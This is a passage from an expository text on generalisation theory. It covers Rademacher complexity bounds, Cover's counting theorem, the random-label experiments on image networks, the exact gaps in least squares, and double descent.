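The older bounds follow from this one. If the classifiers can label the sample in N different ways, Massart's lemma gives R̂(F) ≤ √(2·ln N/n), which has the same form as the union bound. For the threshold classifiers on four points, this upper bound is 0.90, while the true complexity is 0.594. For a class of VC dimension d, chaining gives a complexity of order √(d/n), and Bartlett and Mendelson show that d can be the VC dimension on the sample itself. They conclude that Rademacher bounds are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better, because they depend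 on the observed data.

L is 1 for the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, and 4 for the squared error when predictions and labels both lie between −1 and 1. The error of a classifier that takes the sign of a real-valued score has no finite L, because a tiny change in the score can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The usual remedy is a loss that is 1 for wrong answers and falls linearly to 0 as the score moves from zero to a distance γ, the margin, on the correct side. L is then 1/γ, and right answers with scores less than γ from zero count partly as errors. The test error is at most the average of this loss on the training data plus (2/γ)R(F) and the usual δ term.

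### Random signs in p dimensions

Suppose that a model's output is a weighted sum of p fixed features of the input,

f(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x),

as in linear regression. On the n training inputs, each function f takes n values, which we can treat as a vector v in n-dimensional space. As the parameters θ vary, v moves around a flat subspace through the origin. The subspace has p dimensions, provided that p is at most n and that no feature is a combination of the others on the sample.

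The functions also need a size limit, because doubling a function doubles its correlation with any sign pattern. We require the mean square of f on the sample to be at most 1, so v has length at most √n.

The random signs form a vector σ, whose length is always exactly √n. Its correlation with f is σ·v/n. Since v lies in the subspace, only the part of σ inside the subspace matters, which is its projection Πσ. The best choice of v points in the same direction as Πσ and has the full length √n, so the highest correlation is ‖Πσ‖/√n, where ‖Πσ‖ is the length of the projection. Averaging over the signs gives

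R̂(F) = E‖Πσ‖/√n,

where E stands for the average.

By Pythagoras, ‖Πσ‖² is the sum of the squares of σ's components along p perpendicular directions in the subspace. The signs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so each squared component is 1 on average and E‖Πσ‖² = p. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. Therefore

R̂(F) ≤ √(p/n).

A p-dimensional subspace captures a fraction p/n of the squared length of random noise, and so a fraction √(p/n) of its length, which is the rate. This derivation uses no grids or union bounds, so there is no logarithm to remove. The formula is nearly exact when p is large, because the length of the projection varies little from one sign pattern to another. For p = 100, the complexity is within 1% of √(p/n).

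On four points, we can calculate it for each p:

| p | Functions | Complexity | √(p/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one value for all four points | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 2 | one value for each pair of points | 0.604 | 0.707 |
| 3 | one value for the first pair, separate values for the other two points | 0.854 | 0.866 |
| 4 | a separate value for each point | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | the sum of two parameters for each point | 1 | 1.414 |

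A projection is never longer than the original vector, so the complexity cannot exceed 1. In this model, it grows as √(p/n) until it reaches 1 at p = n, where over-parameterisation begins. The subspace then fills the whole space, and Πσ equals σ. For every pattern of signs, the class then contains a function that fits it exactly. Further parameters add no new dimensions on the sample, only more ways to produce the same n values. With 50,000 examples, the complexity is about 0.1 for 500 parameters, 0.32 for 5,000 and 1 for 50,000. For a million parameters it is still 1, although √(p/n) is 4.5.

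The growth may be slower or end earlier if some features are redundant on the data. For example, if the corner pixels are black in every training photograph, their weights count towards p but don't affect the subspace. The complexity depends on the subspace's dimension, which is at most p.

One detail needs repair before this result can go into the bound on the gap. We limited the size of the functions on the training inputs, so the class depends on the sample, whereas symmetrisation requires a class fixed in advance. Limiting the mean square over the whole distribution solves this, and the average complexity is still at most √(p/n). (Limiting the size of the weights instead can give a bound that does not contain p at all.)

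With the repaired class, however, the complexity of the predictions can keep growing after p = n, because an over-parameterised function may be small on most inputs and very large on the training inputs. The ceiling now comes from the loss. Losses between 0 and 1 have complexity at most 1/2, so the first term of the bound on the gap can be capped at 1. If L is 1, the formula 2L√(p/n) reaches this cap at p = n/4. From there on, the first term stays at 1 and the bound is vacuous.

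### The worst function in the class

Rademacher complexity also bounds the worst gap from below. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the name "desymmetrization" for the reverse argument. For losses between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues give both directions together:

R/2 − √(ln 2/(2n)) ≤ average worst gap ≤ 2R.

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, defined with the absolute value, and the worst gap is the largest difference between training and test loss in either direction. With R = 0.1 and a million examples, the average worst gap is between 0.049 and 0.2.

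The reverse argument starts by subtracting the expected value from each loss and multiplying the result by a random sign. Replacing the expected value with the loss on a ghost example can only increase the average maximum. Each example and its ghost are interchangeable, so the signs don't affect this average and can be dropped. This leaves the difference between a function's average losses on two samples, and the maximum of that difference is on average at most twice the average worst gap.

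The correction of order 1/√n is necessary because random signs rarely cancel completely. A class whose only function has a loss of 1 on every example has no generalisation gap, but its complexity is about 0.8/√n when defined with absolute values.

If the losses have a Rademacher complexity of order √(p/n) and p is large, some function in the class has a training loss that differs from its test loss by an amount of that order. A sharper proof could therefore tighten a uniform convergence bound, which must hold for the whole class, by at most a constant factor.

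Training may not select that function. The function may even do much worse on the training data than on new data, and a method that minimises training loss would avoid it. Conversely, a class that can label every photograph independently contains a function that is right on all the training photographs and wrong on all others. That function's gap is 1, even if training finds a different function that is right almost everywhere.

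Bartlett and colleagues call it "crude" to bound the trained function's gap by the worst gap in its class, but add that in many situations nobody can improve on this by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. Except for trivial classes, the method cannot prove a rate faster than 1/√n. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) avoids this limit by measuring complexity only on the functions with a small training error.

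## Does any learner have a gap as large as the bound?

Desymmetrisation proves that some function in a class has a gap of the same order as the Rademacher complexity, but training may never produce that function. Some learners do have gaps of this size, and the simplest way to get such a gap is to train on labels that carry no information.

### Labels from a coin

Suppose that every label, in the training data and in new data, is a fair coin toss (+1 or −1) that has nothing to do with the input. Every classifier then has a test error of 1/2. A classifier whose outputs have correlation c with the training labels has a training error of (1 − c)/2, so the best-fitting classifier is the one with the highest correlation. The labels now play the same part as the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity, and the highest correlation is R̂(F) on average. Therefore

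average gap of the best-fitting classifier = 1/2 − (1 − R̂(F))/2 = R̂(F)/2.

The threshold classifiers on four points, for example, have a complexity of 0.594. On average, the best of them gets 20.3% of coin-toss labels wrong, so the gap is 0.297.

The upper bound for classifiers was R(F) plus a small term for δ. On coin-toss data, it is therefore only about twice the real gap of a learner that minimises training error. Any bound that depends only on the class and the inputs must also hold for coin-toss data, so it cannot be smaller than half of R(F).

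Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, use the identity to explain Rademacher bounds informally. A learner should overfit most when there is nothing to learn, so its gap on random labels should exceed its gap on real labels. They stress that this is only a heuristic and that the proven bound is twice as large.

### The averaging rule

For linear classifiers, we can calculate the gap of one simple learner almost exactly. Take n inputs whose p coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, and label them by coin tosses. The learner adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label,

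w = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ,

and predicts the sign of w·x. Abbara and colleagues call this Hebb's rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

The rule gets the j-th training example right if yⱼ(w·xⱼ) is positive. This quantity has two parts:

yⱼ(w·xⱼ) = ‖xⱼ‖² + (the sum of yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) over all other examples i).

The first part is the example's own contribution to w. It is always positive and close to p. The second part is noise from the other examples. It adds up n − 1 independent terms with mean 0 and variance of about p, so it has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about √(np). The rule makes a mistake only if the noise falls below −p, which is √(p/n) standard deviations below its mean. With Φ for the normal distribution function,

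training error ≈ Φ(−√(p/n)).

A new example has made no contribution to w, so only the noise is left and the test error is 1/2. For n = 10,000, the results are:

| p | √(p/n) | Training error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

When p is much smaller than n, the gap is about 0.4 × √(p/n), so quadrupling the number of parameters doubles the gap and quadrupling the number of examples halves it. As p approaches n, the gap grows more slowly, because the training error cannot fall below 0 and the gap cannot exceed 1/2.

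The averaging rule is not designed to minimise training error. Since all classifiers have the same test error on this data, the linear classifier with the lowest training error has a gap at least as large as the averaging rule's. Abbara and colleagues combine the lower bound from the averaging rule with the upper bound from the VC dimension to prove that the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers on such inputs is exactly of order √(p/n).

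### When random labels become separable

A linear classifier that fits as closely as possible reaches the ceiling much sooner. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem gives the point at which such a classifier can fit every label assigned by coin toss. Cover proved the theorem in a 1964 technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and published it in 1965.

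Let S(n, p) be the number of ways in which a flat boundary through the origin of p-dimensional space can divide n points into a plus side and a minus side. The points must be in general position, meaning that any p of them are linearly independent. Now add one more point. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, and the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise, it gives rise to only one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so S(n, p − 1) of the old labellings count twice. This gives the recursion that Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, solves step by step:

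S(n + 1, p) = S(n, p) + S(n, p − 1),

S(n, p) = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p − 1)].

In the plane, for example, a line through the origin can produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four points.

Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a boundary can separate random labels, which is also the probability of fewer than p heads in n − 1 coin tosses. This probability is 1/2 when n = 2p, and if p is large, it falls sharply around that point. With 1,000 parameters, a linear classifier can fit random labels on 1,900 points about 99% of the time, but on 2,100 points only about 1.5% of the time. Cover therefore proposed two random patterns per weight as the natural capacity of such a classifier. This is twice the VC dimension, which is p because the classifier must be able to fit every labelling, not just nearly all of them.

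With 10,000 examples, the best-fitting linear classifier thus has a gap of 1/2 from about 5,000 parameters onwards. The averaging rule's gap at about 5,000 parameters is 0.26. With 100 parameters, the best-fitting classifier's gap is at least the averaging rule's 0.04 and at most 0.17, where the upper limit comes from putting Cover's count into Massart's lemma.

Abbara and colleagues narrow the range with methods from statistical physics. They treat the weight vector as the state of a physical system and the number of misclassified training examples as its energy. The best-fitting classifier is then the state of lowest energy, called the ground state. On coin-toss labels, the average ground-state energy is n(1 − R)/2, where R is the Rademacher complexity, so calculating one gives the other. Physicists had been calculating such energies since the 1980s for models related to spin glasses (disordered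 magnets), mainly with the replica method, which is powerful but not fully rigorous.

In the limit of large n and p, the calculated complexity is 1 up to n = 2p, as Cover's theorem requires, and then falls, eventually as √(p/n). This square root comes from a refined version of the replica method. The simplest version gives a cube root, which must be wrong because it would eventually exceed the VC bound. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the capacity drops from 2 to about 0.83 random labels per weight. The number of classifiers explains most of this drop, since there are only 2^p of them and they have almost no chance of fitting many more than p random labels.

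The same paper also considers labels that follow a rule. A "teacher" network labels the inputs, and a "student" network of the same design learns from the labelled examples. For a two-layer network trained on many examples, the gap is of order p/n, but the complexity is still of order √(p/n), apart from a factor that depends weakly on the number of hidden units.

The averaging rule behaves similarly. With p = 100, n = 10,000 and labels from a linear teacher, its test error is about 0.040 and its training error about 0.035. The gap is 0.005, an eighth of its value on coin-toss labels, although only the labels differ. Each training example still contributes to w, but its contribution changes the prediction only for the few examples near the boundary.

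### Lower bounds that hold for every learner

Coin-toss labels produce a large gap but no excess risk, because no classifier in the class has a test error below 1/2. The excess risk can be large only if the labels contain a signal that would substantially lower the test error but that the learner can easily miss.

Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, and these inputs occur equally often. At each input, the label is +1 with probability either 0.55 or 0.45, decided by a hidden coin toss. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the sample contains each input about 100 times. The best the learner can do is predict the label that appears more often in the sample at each input, but this is the wrong choice at about 16% of the inputs. Each wrong choice raises the error at that input from 0.45 to 0.55, so the excess risk is about 0.016.

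This is an average over the hidden coin tosses, and no learner can have a lower one. So for every learner, at least one outcome of the tosses is at least as bad as this average. IISc's *Complexity theory based lower bounds* uses the same step, from an average over many distributions to a single bad one. The calculation works for other values of d and n because a learner cannot reliably detect a bias much smaller than √(d/n) from about n/d observations. A bias of about √(d/n) gives an excess risk of the same order.

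According to *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016), every learner has some distribution on which its excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64, if n is at least 12.8d. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million examples, this lower bound is 0.0018, while the VC bound on the gap was 0.13. The two bounds have the same rate, but their constants differ by a factor of about 70.

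These results hold "for the worst distribution", meaning the distribution on which the learner does worst, chosen after the learner and n are fixed. This distribution can change with n. If we keep the probabilities at 0.55 and 0.45 and increase n to 100,000, the learner chooses the wrong label at fewer than 0.1% of the inputs. The excess risk falls to about 0.00008, compared with 0.005 at the square-root rate. To keep the excess risk at the square-root rate, we would have to move the probabilities closer to 0.5 as n grows. The error on any one task can therefore fall faster than 1/√n, even when the worst-case lower bound is of order √(d/n).

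*Risk bounds for statistical learning* measures how clear the signal is by the smallest difference h between the probabilities of the two labels at any input. The worst case starts to improve once h exceeds about √(d/n). In the example, h is 0.1, so the improvement starts at about 10,000 examples.

If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, the best possible rate is d/n. The bad distribution now has one very common input and d − 1 rare ones, each rare one with probability 1/n. Any given rare input is missing from the training data about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess its label. Averaged over the possible labels, the error is about 0.18(d − 1)/n.

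*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles the cases in between. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of L*, the lowest excess risk that any learner can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

√(L*·d/n) + d/n.

With d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, this is 0.001 for L* = 0, about 0.004 for L* = 0.01 and about 0.017 for L* = 0.25. The square root therefore appears only when the data are noisy or the class does not contain the right function. The learner in the paper is specially constructed, and the known bound for plain minimisation of training error has extra logarithmic factors.

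A learner can fail on a very large class even without noise. Suppose a class can label some 2n points in every possible way. A learner with n examples sees at most half of these points and has to guess the rest, so its average error is at least 1/4. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia conclude that, for every learner, there is a noise-free distribution on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The worst-case theorems therefore don't guarantee low error for a network that can fit almost any labels.

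### Image networks on random labels

Standard image networks are of this kind, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found in a simple experiment. They trained several networks on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They did not change the networks, the pictures or the training settings, such as the learning rate. The following gaps are for training without any explicit regularisation, the standard measures against overfitting:

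| Network | Parameters | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Inception and AlexNet are small versions of well-known convolutional networks. Batch normalisation is a way of rescaling signals inside a network during training. All five networks fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels, and their accuracy on the test pictures was about 10%, the same as guessing.

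Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones. The networks also fitted the training set after the researchers replaced the pictures with random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels with no changes to its settings. When trained on the true labels, again without regularisation, it classified 59.8% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

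AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Martin and Mahoney (2017) write in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* that they found the fitting of random labels "not so easy" to reproduce. But Inception still fitted 91.2% of the random labels on ImageNet with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

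Rademacher complexity measures almost exactly how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Its definition uses two signs and Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but two-way labels should be easier to fit. The complexity of these networks on the training pictures must then be close to 1, its maximum. No function can do better than fitting every label, so the search cannot have missed a better one. If a network fits one set of 50,000 random signs perfectly, the complexity is at least 0.989 with 95% confidence, by McDiarmid's inequality. The Rademacher bound on the gap is then about 1, which is vacuous.

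Zhang and colleagues also prove that much smaller networks can do this. A two-layer ReLU network with 2n + k parameters can produce any outputs on n different inputs with k coordinates each. To prove this, they project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and place one hidden unit just before each point. Each unit outputs 0 for all earlier points, so it can correct the output at its own point without changing the outputs at those points. They can therefore set all n outputs by working from left to right. For the cropped CIFAR-10 pictures in the experiment, which have 2,352 coordinates each, 102,352 parameters are enough. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

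### What the experiment rules out

The last two columns of the table have the same p, n and pictures and differ only in the labels, yet Inception's gap is 0.14 in one and 0.90 in the other. No quantity that ignores the labels can account for the difference. So p/n, the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole class cannot explain the small gap on true labels. Neither can uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example is replaced, whatever the labels.

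Parameter count does not explain the differences between the five networks either, because the network with the fewest parameters has the largest gap on true labels.

The "effective" class of functions that training can reach is also rich, even if it is only a small part of what a network can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why replacing the full class with this smaller one therefore fails as a defence. If the effective class were simple, training error would have to be close to test error. Test error on random labels is high, so training error would have to be high too. But ordinary training reached functions that fit the random labels.

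The theorems are still correct, since they guarantee a small gap only when the complexity is small. As Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, a simple class is necessary for a guarantee that covers every distribution, but a network can do well on photographs without one. Martin and Mahoney similarly think that the theory of typical cases in statistical physics, which can describe sudden changes in performance as data or noise vary, suits neural networks better than worst-case bounds do. But their own model reproduces the findings only qualitatively.

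The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how confidently it classifies the training examples, because these can differ between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels. Nagarajan and Kolter later raised a serious objection to many of these bounds.

### Memorising and generalising at once

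A model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well, though before these results many statisticians took such a fit as a sign that it would predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe experiments by Mikhail Belkin and others in 2018 that also found this in kernel machines, an older type of model that is linear in a very large set of features.

A small change to the memoriser that stored its training photographs shows how the two can go together. Suppose it applies a good general rule to new photographs instead of guessing, and uses the stored labels only for photographs it has already seen. It can still fit any labels, so its class has a complexity of 1. Yet its test error is that of the good rule, because new photographs almost never match stored ones. Isola (2024), in *NN Generalization*, hypothesises that real networks similarly learn a function that is the sum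 of a simple part, which predicts, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise near individual training points.

Such a learner can have a large gap that never shrinks. Suppose that 10% of all labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. No classifier can have a test error below 0.1. A classifier that fits the training data perfectly has a training error of 0, so its gap is at least 0.1 however many examples there are. A bound on the gap can still be informative for such learners, because a bound of 0.12 would show that the classifier is nearly as good as possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that these bounds must be vacuous. But no bound that falls to zero as n grows can be true for such learners, whatever it uses in place of p. Their excess risk can still become very small, and it is zero for the modified memoriser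 with the best possible rule.

The remaining problem is to explain why training finds a good rule between the training points when the network could represent many bad ones. A common answer is that training tends to find simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems are about simple classes of functions, and say they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to a small gap. Wilson would disagree, because bounds based on compressed size do apply to single functions. But these bounds require the compression method to be fixed before seeing the data, and a function that compresses well under one method can compress badly under another.

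## When does the gap grow in proportion to parameters, not their square root?

Coin-toss labels produced gaps of order √(p/n), but Abbara and colleagues found a gap of order p/n when a teacher network generated the labels, which is much smaller when p is far below n. Linear regression also has a gap of order p/n. With normally distributed inputs, we can calculate that gap exactly for any number of parameters, including in over-parameterised models, where neither p/n nor √(p/n) describes it.

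### The exact gap in least squares

Suppose each output is y = β·x + ε, where the p coordinates of the input x are independent standard normal variables, β is the vector of true coefficients, and ε is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Least squares chooses the coefficients with the smallest average squared error on n examples. The loss is the squared error, so no method can have a test loss below σ².

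As the coefficients vary, the n predictions move around a p-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, as they did in the calculation of Rademacher complexity. The true values β·x lie in this subspace, so least squares can fit them perfectly. It also fits whatever part of the noise lies in the subspace, which on average is a fraction p/n of the noise's squared length. Therefore

average training loss = σ²(1 − p/n).

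Fitting this noise moves the estimated coefficients away from β, which causes errors on new inputs. For p ≤ n − 2,

average test loss = σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, credit this second formula to a 1983 paper by Breiman and Freedman. Subtracting the training loss gives

average gap = σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1)),

which is close to 2σ²p/n when p is much smaller than n. Half of the gap comes from a training loss below σ² and half from a test loss above it. With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the gap is 0.020 for 10 parameters and 0.040 for 20, so doubling the parameters doubles the gap. The square-root rule would give 0.10 and 0.14.

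*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that many non-normal input distributions give the same gap when n and p are large and p/n is fixed below 1. The gap also does not depend on the size of β.

These are averages over training samples. In any one sample, the training loss varies by about σ²√(2/n), because the noise happens to be larger or smaller than usual. With 1,000 examples this is 0.045σ², more than twice the average gap of a model with 10 parameters. A gap measured on one sample can therefore be of order 1/√n even though the average gap is of order p/n.

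### Mallows' Cp and Akaike's criterion

Statisticians have used the linear rule since the 1970s to choose between models. Mallows' Cp adds 2σ²p/n to each model's training loss and selects the model with the lowest total. The random variation in the noise hardly affects this choice, because all the models share the same training sample.

According to Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, the penalty is exactly the average gap if the new examples have the same inputs as the training examples and differ only in their noise. This follows from a formula that holds for any method of prediction:

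average gap on the same inputs = (2/n) × [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)].

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for the i-th training example, and the covariance measures how strongly an example's own noise affects its prediction. In least squares, the covariances add up to σ²p. Statisticians call this sum divided by σ² a method's degrees of freedom.

New inputs make the gap larger. With normal inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani's corrected penalty is

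(σ²p/n) × (2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)),

which equals the exact gap above. For n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, Mallows' penalty is 0.20 at p = 100, where the true gap is 0.21. At p = 500, it is 1.00 and the true gap is 1.50. Rosset and Tibshirani also prove that in least squares new inputs never reduce the average test loss, whatever their distribution, as long as the noise is independent of the inputs.

Akaike's information criterion selects the model with the smallest value of 2p − 2·ln(likelihood), where the likelihood is the probability (or density) that the fitted model gives to the training data. For normal noise of known variance, −2·ln(likelihood) is n/σ² times the training loss plus a constant. Dividing the criterion by n/σ² therefore gives Mallows' Cp plus a constant.

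Akaike's criterion also applies outside regression. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, the criterion predicts a gap of p/n. A model with 1,000 parameters and a million examples should then have a gap of about 0.001, whereas the square-root rate would give about 0.03. The derivation assumes that n is large, that the model can represent the truth, and that only one setting of the parameters does so, an assumption that neural networks violate.

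### Why the rate is linear

The square root of p/n does appear in least squares, but it appears twice. Let r be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the fitted predictions and the true values β·x. The test loss is then σ² + r². On the training data, straying from the truth also has a benefit, because the deviation can match some of the noise. By the Rademacher calculation, the best deviation of size 1 has an average product with the noise of about σ√(p/n). Hence

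training loss ≈ σ² + r² − 2rσ√(p/n).

The gap is the last term, 2rσ√(p/n). Least squares minimises the training loss, which sets r to σ√(p/n) and makes the gap 2σ²p/n. The gap is proportional to p/n because r and the factor multiplying it, 2σ√(p/n), are both proportional to √(p/n). If r were fixed at 1, only the second factor would grow, and the gap would follow the square-root rate.

When the labels are coin tosses, the best prediction in squared error is 0. A classifier that must output +1 or −1 is always at distance 1 from it, whereas a regression can predict values close to 0 when it has little evidence. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, the regression's gap is 0.020, while the averaging rule, a classifier, has a gap of 0.16 in squared error (four times the error rate). With 400 parameters, the gaps are 0.082 and 0.32. Quadrupling the parameters therefore roughly quadruples the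 regression's gap but only doubles the classifier's.

When the labels contain a clear signal, a classifier's test error is close to that of the best one in its class only if the two disagree on few inputs. Suppose that at every input the probabilities of the two labels differ by h, and that the best classifier always picks the likelier one. A classifier that disagrees with it on a fraction q of inputs has a test error higher by hq. On the training data, it can gain an advantage of order √(q·p/n), because the two classifiers differ on only about a fraction q of the examples. This advantage exceeds the added test error only while q is below about p/(h²n), and at that value of q both are about p/(hn). This is smaller than √(p/n) once h exceeds √(p/n), the same threshold at which the worst-case bounds started to improve.

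### Localisation

Ordinary Rademacher complexity cannot capture this effect because it includes functions far from the best one, which training would never produce. Local Rademacher complexity includes only functions within a certain distance of the best one. For linear functions whose mean-square distance from the truth is at most s, the local complexity is of order √(s·p/n).

A proof can use this repeatedly. Ignoring constants, suppose p/n = 0.01 and s starts at 1. The complexity is then 0.1, so the fitted function has a mean-square distance of at most about 0.1. Functions within that distance have a complexity of √(0.1 × 0.01), or 0.032, which lowers the limit on the distance to about 0.032. The next rounds give 0.018 and 0.013, and the sequence converges to 0.01, which is p/n.

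In *Local Rademacher complexities*, Bartlett and colleagues avoid the repetition by solving directly for the fixed point, the value of s at which the local complexity equals s. Their method requires that the bound on the complexity grow no faster than √s, which ensures that there is only one positive fixed point. When the bound is √(s·p/n), that fixed point is s = p/n.

This argument relies on the curvature of the squared loss, because straying by r costs r² however noisy the data are. The error rate of a classifier has no such curvature, but it fluctuates less when it is small. If a fixed classifier has an error rate L, the variance of its error on one example is at most L, so its training error fluctuates by at most about √(L/n). Using this variance in the proof leads to a bound on the excess risk of order

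√(L·p/n) + p/n,

where L is now the lowest error rate in the class and we leave out logarithmic factors. This has the same form as the optimal rate in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, with p in place of the VC dimension. The linear term is the larger one once L falls below p/n.

Researchers use different names for these two routes. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) uses "fast rates" for the improvement from strongly curved losses and "optimistic rates" for bounds that improve when the problem is easier. Both usually concern excess risk, but the gap in a single sample also includes the fluctuation of the best function's training loss. This fluctuation is of order √(L/n) for the error rate and does not depend on p.

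The linear rate also holds for some nonlinear models. In *Overparametrized models*, Montanari (2025) considers a single artificial neuron with d inputs and a smooth, increasing activation function. Given n examples, with n at least about d·ln d, gradient descent finds weights whose excess risk is at most of order d·ln n/n, which is linear in the number of parameters apart from the logarithm.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence about the dependence on n in larger networks. The researchers trained under-parameterised networks of several designs on standard datasets. As n grew, the difference between the test loss and its infinite-data limit shrank in proportion to 1/n, whatever the design or dataset. They argue that a finite sample disturbs the training loss by random amounts with a variance of order 1/n. If training responds smoothly, the first-order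 effects of these disturbances average out, leaving an effect proportional to their variance. The experiments measured excess test loss rather than the gap, and they do not show how that loss depends on p. In over-parameterised networks, the excess loss fell as a power of 1/n, with an exponent that was usually between 0 and 1 and depended on the data.

### More parameters than examples

When p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the coefficient vector stays in the n-dimensional subspace that the inputs span. Only one exact fit lies in this subspace. Every other exact fit equals it plus a perpendicular component, which increases the norm without changing the predictions on the training data.

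For the normal inputs above and p ≥ n + 2, Belkin and colleagues' formula gives

average test loss = σ² + σ²n/(p − n − 1) + ‖β‖²(1 − n/p),

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. The second term is the damage from fitting noise. The third is the part of β that training cannot detect, because n random inputs span only a fraction n/p of the directions. Since the training loss is 0, the gap equals the test loss. For n = 1,000 and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1:

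| p | √(p/n) | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 900 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 10.09 | 9.99 |
| 2,000 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.16 | 0 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

The gap is smaller than √(p/n) up to about 200 parameters, then rises far above it. At 999, 1,000 and 1,001 parameters, the average test loss is infinite. With more parameters than that, the gap falls while √(p/n) keeps growing. A gap above √(p/n) does not contradict the uniform convergence theorems, because they assume a bounded loss and squared error is unbounded.

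A single training example shows why the average error can be infinite. With one parameter, the estimate is y/x, which differs from the true coefficient by ε/x. Since x is sometimes very close to 0, the average squared error is infinite. With p parameters, the minimum-norm solution spreads the fit over all p coordinates, and the noise contributes a squared error of ε²/‖x‖². This averages σ²/(p − 2), which is 0.1σ² with 12 parameters and 0.01σ² with 102.

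With more examples, the problem comes from directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Fitting noise in such a direction takes a very large coefficient, which produces large errors on new inputs. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) traces the excess risk of gradient descent to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the training inputs in the direction where they vary least, excluding directions where they don't vary at all. As p grows, this variance falls almost to zero near p = n and then rises again.

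Fitting the training data exactly is not enough to cause a peak. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, point out that a method need not have a peak if it avoids dividing by such small variances. Their example is a method based on principal components, which fits its data exactly and has no peak.

### Double descent

In double descent, test loss falls as p increases, rises to a peak near p = n, and then falls again. The name is recent, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak to earlier theoretical work by Opper and others, and to Duin's experiments with linear classifiers on real data.

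A large model can still predict poorly after the second descent. In the table, the test loss of 2.01 at 10,000 parameters is slightly worse than the loss of 2 from always predicting 0. The minimum-norm solution has so many coordinates that it captures little of the signal. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that when all features have the same variance and the model contains the truth, the best test loss always occurs below p = n.

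More parameters can help if smaller models leave out relevant features. In an example from Belkin and colleagues, the output depends on 100 features, with ‖β‖² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and there are 40 training examples. The learner uses p randomly chosen features, and the omitted ones act as extra noise. Their formula gives a test loss of 1.04 with no features and 1.72 with 20. The loss becomes infinite around 40 features and falls to its lowest value, 0.67, with all 100.

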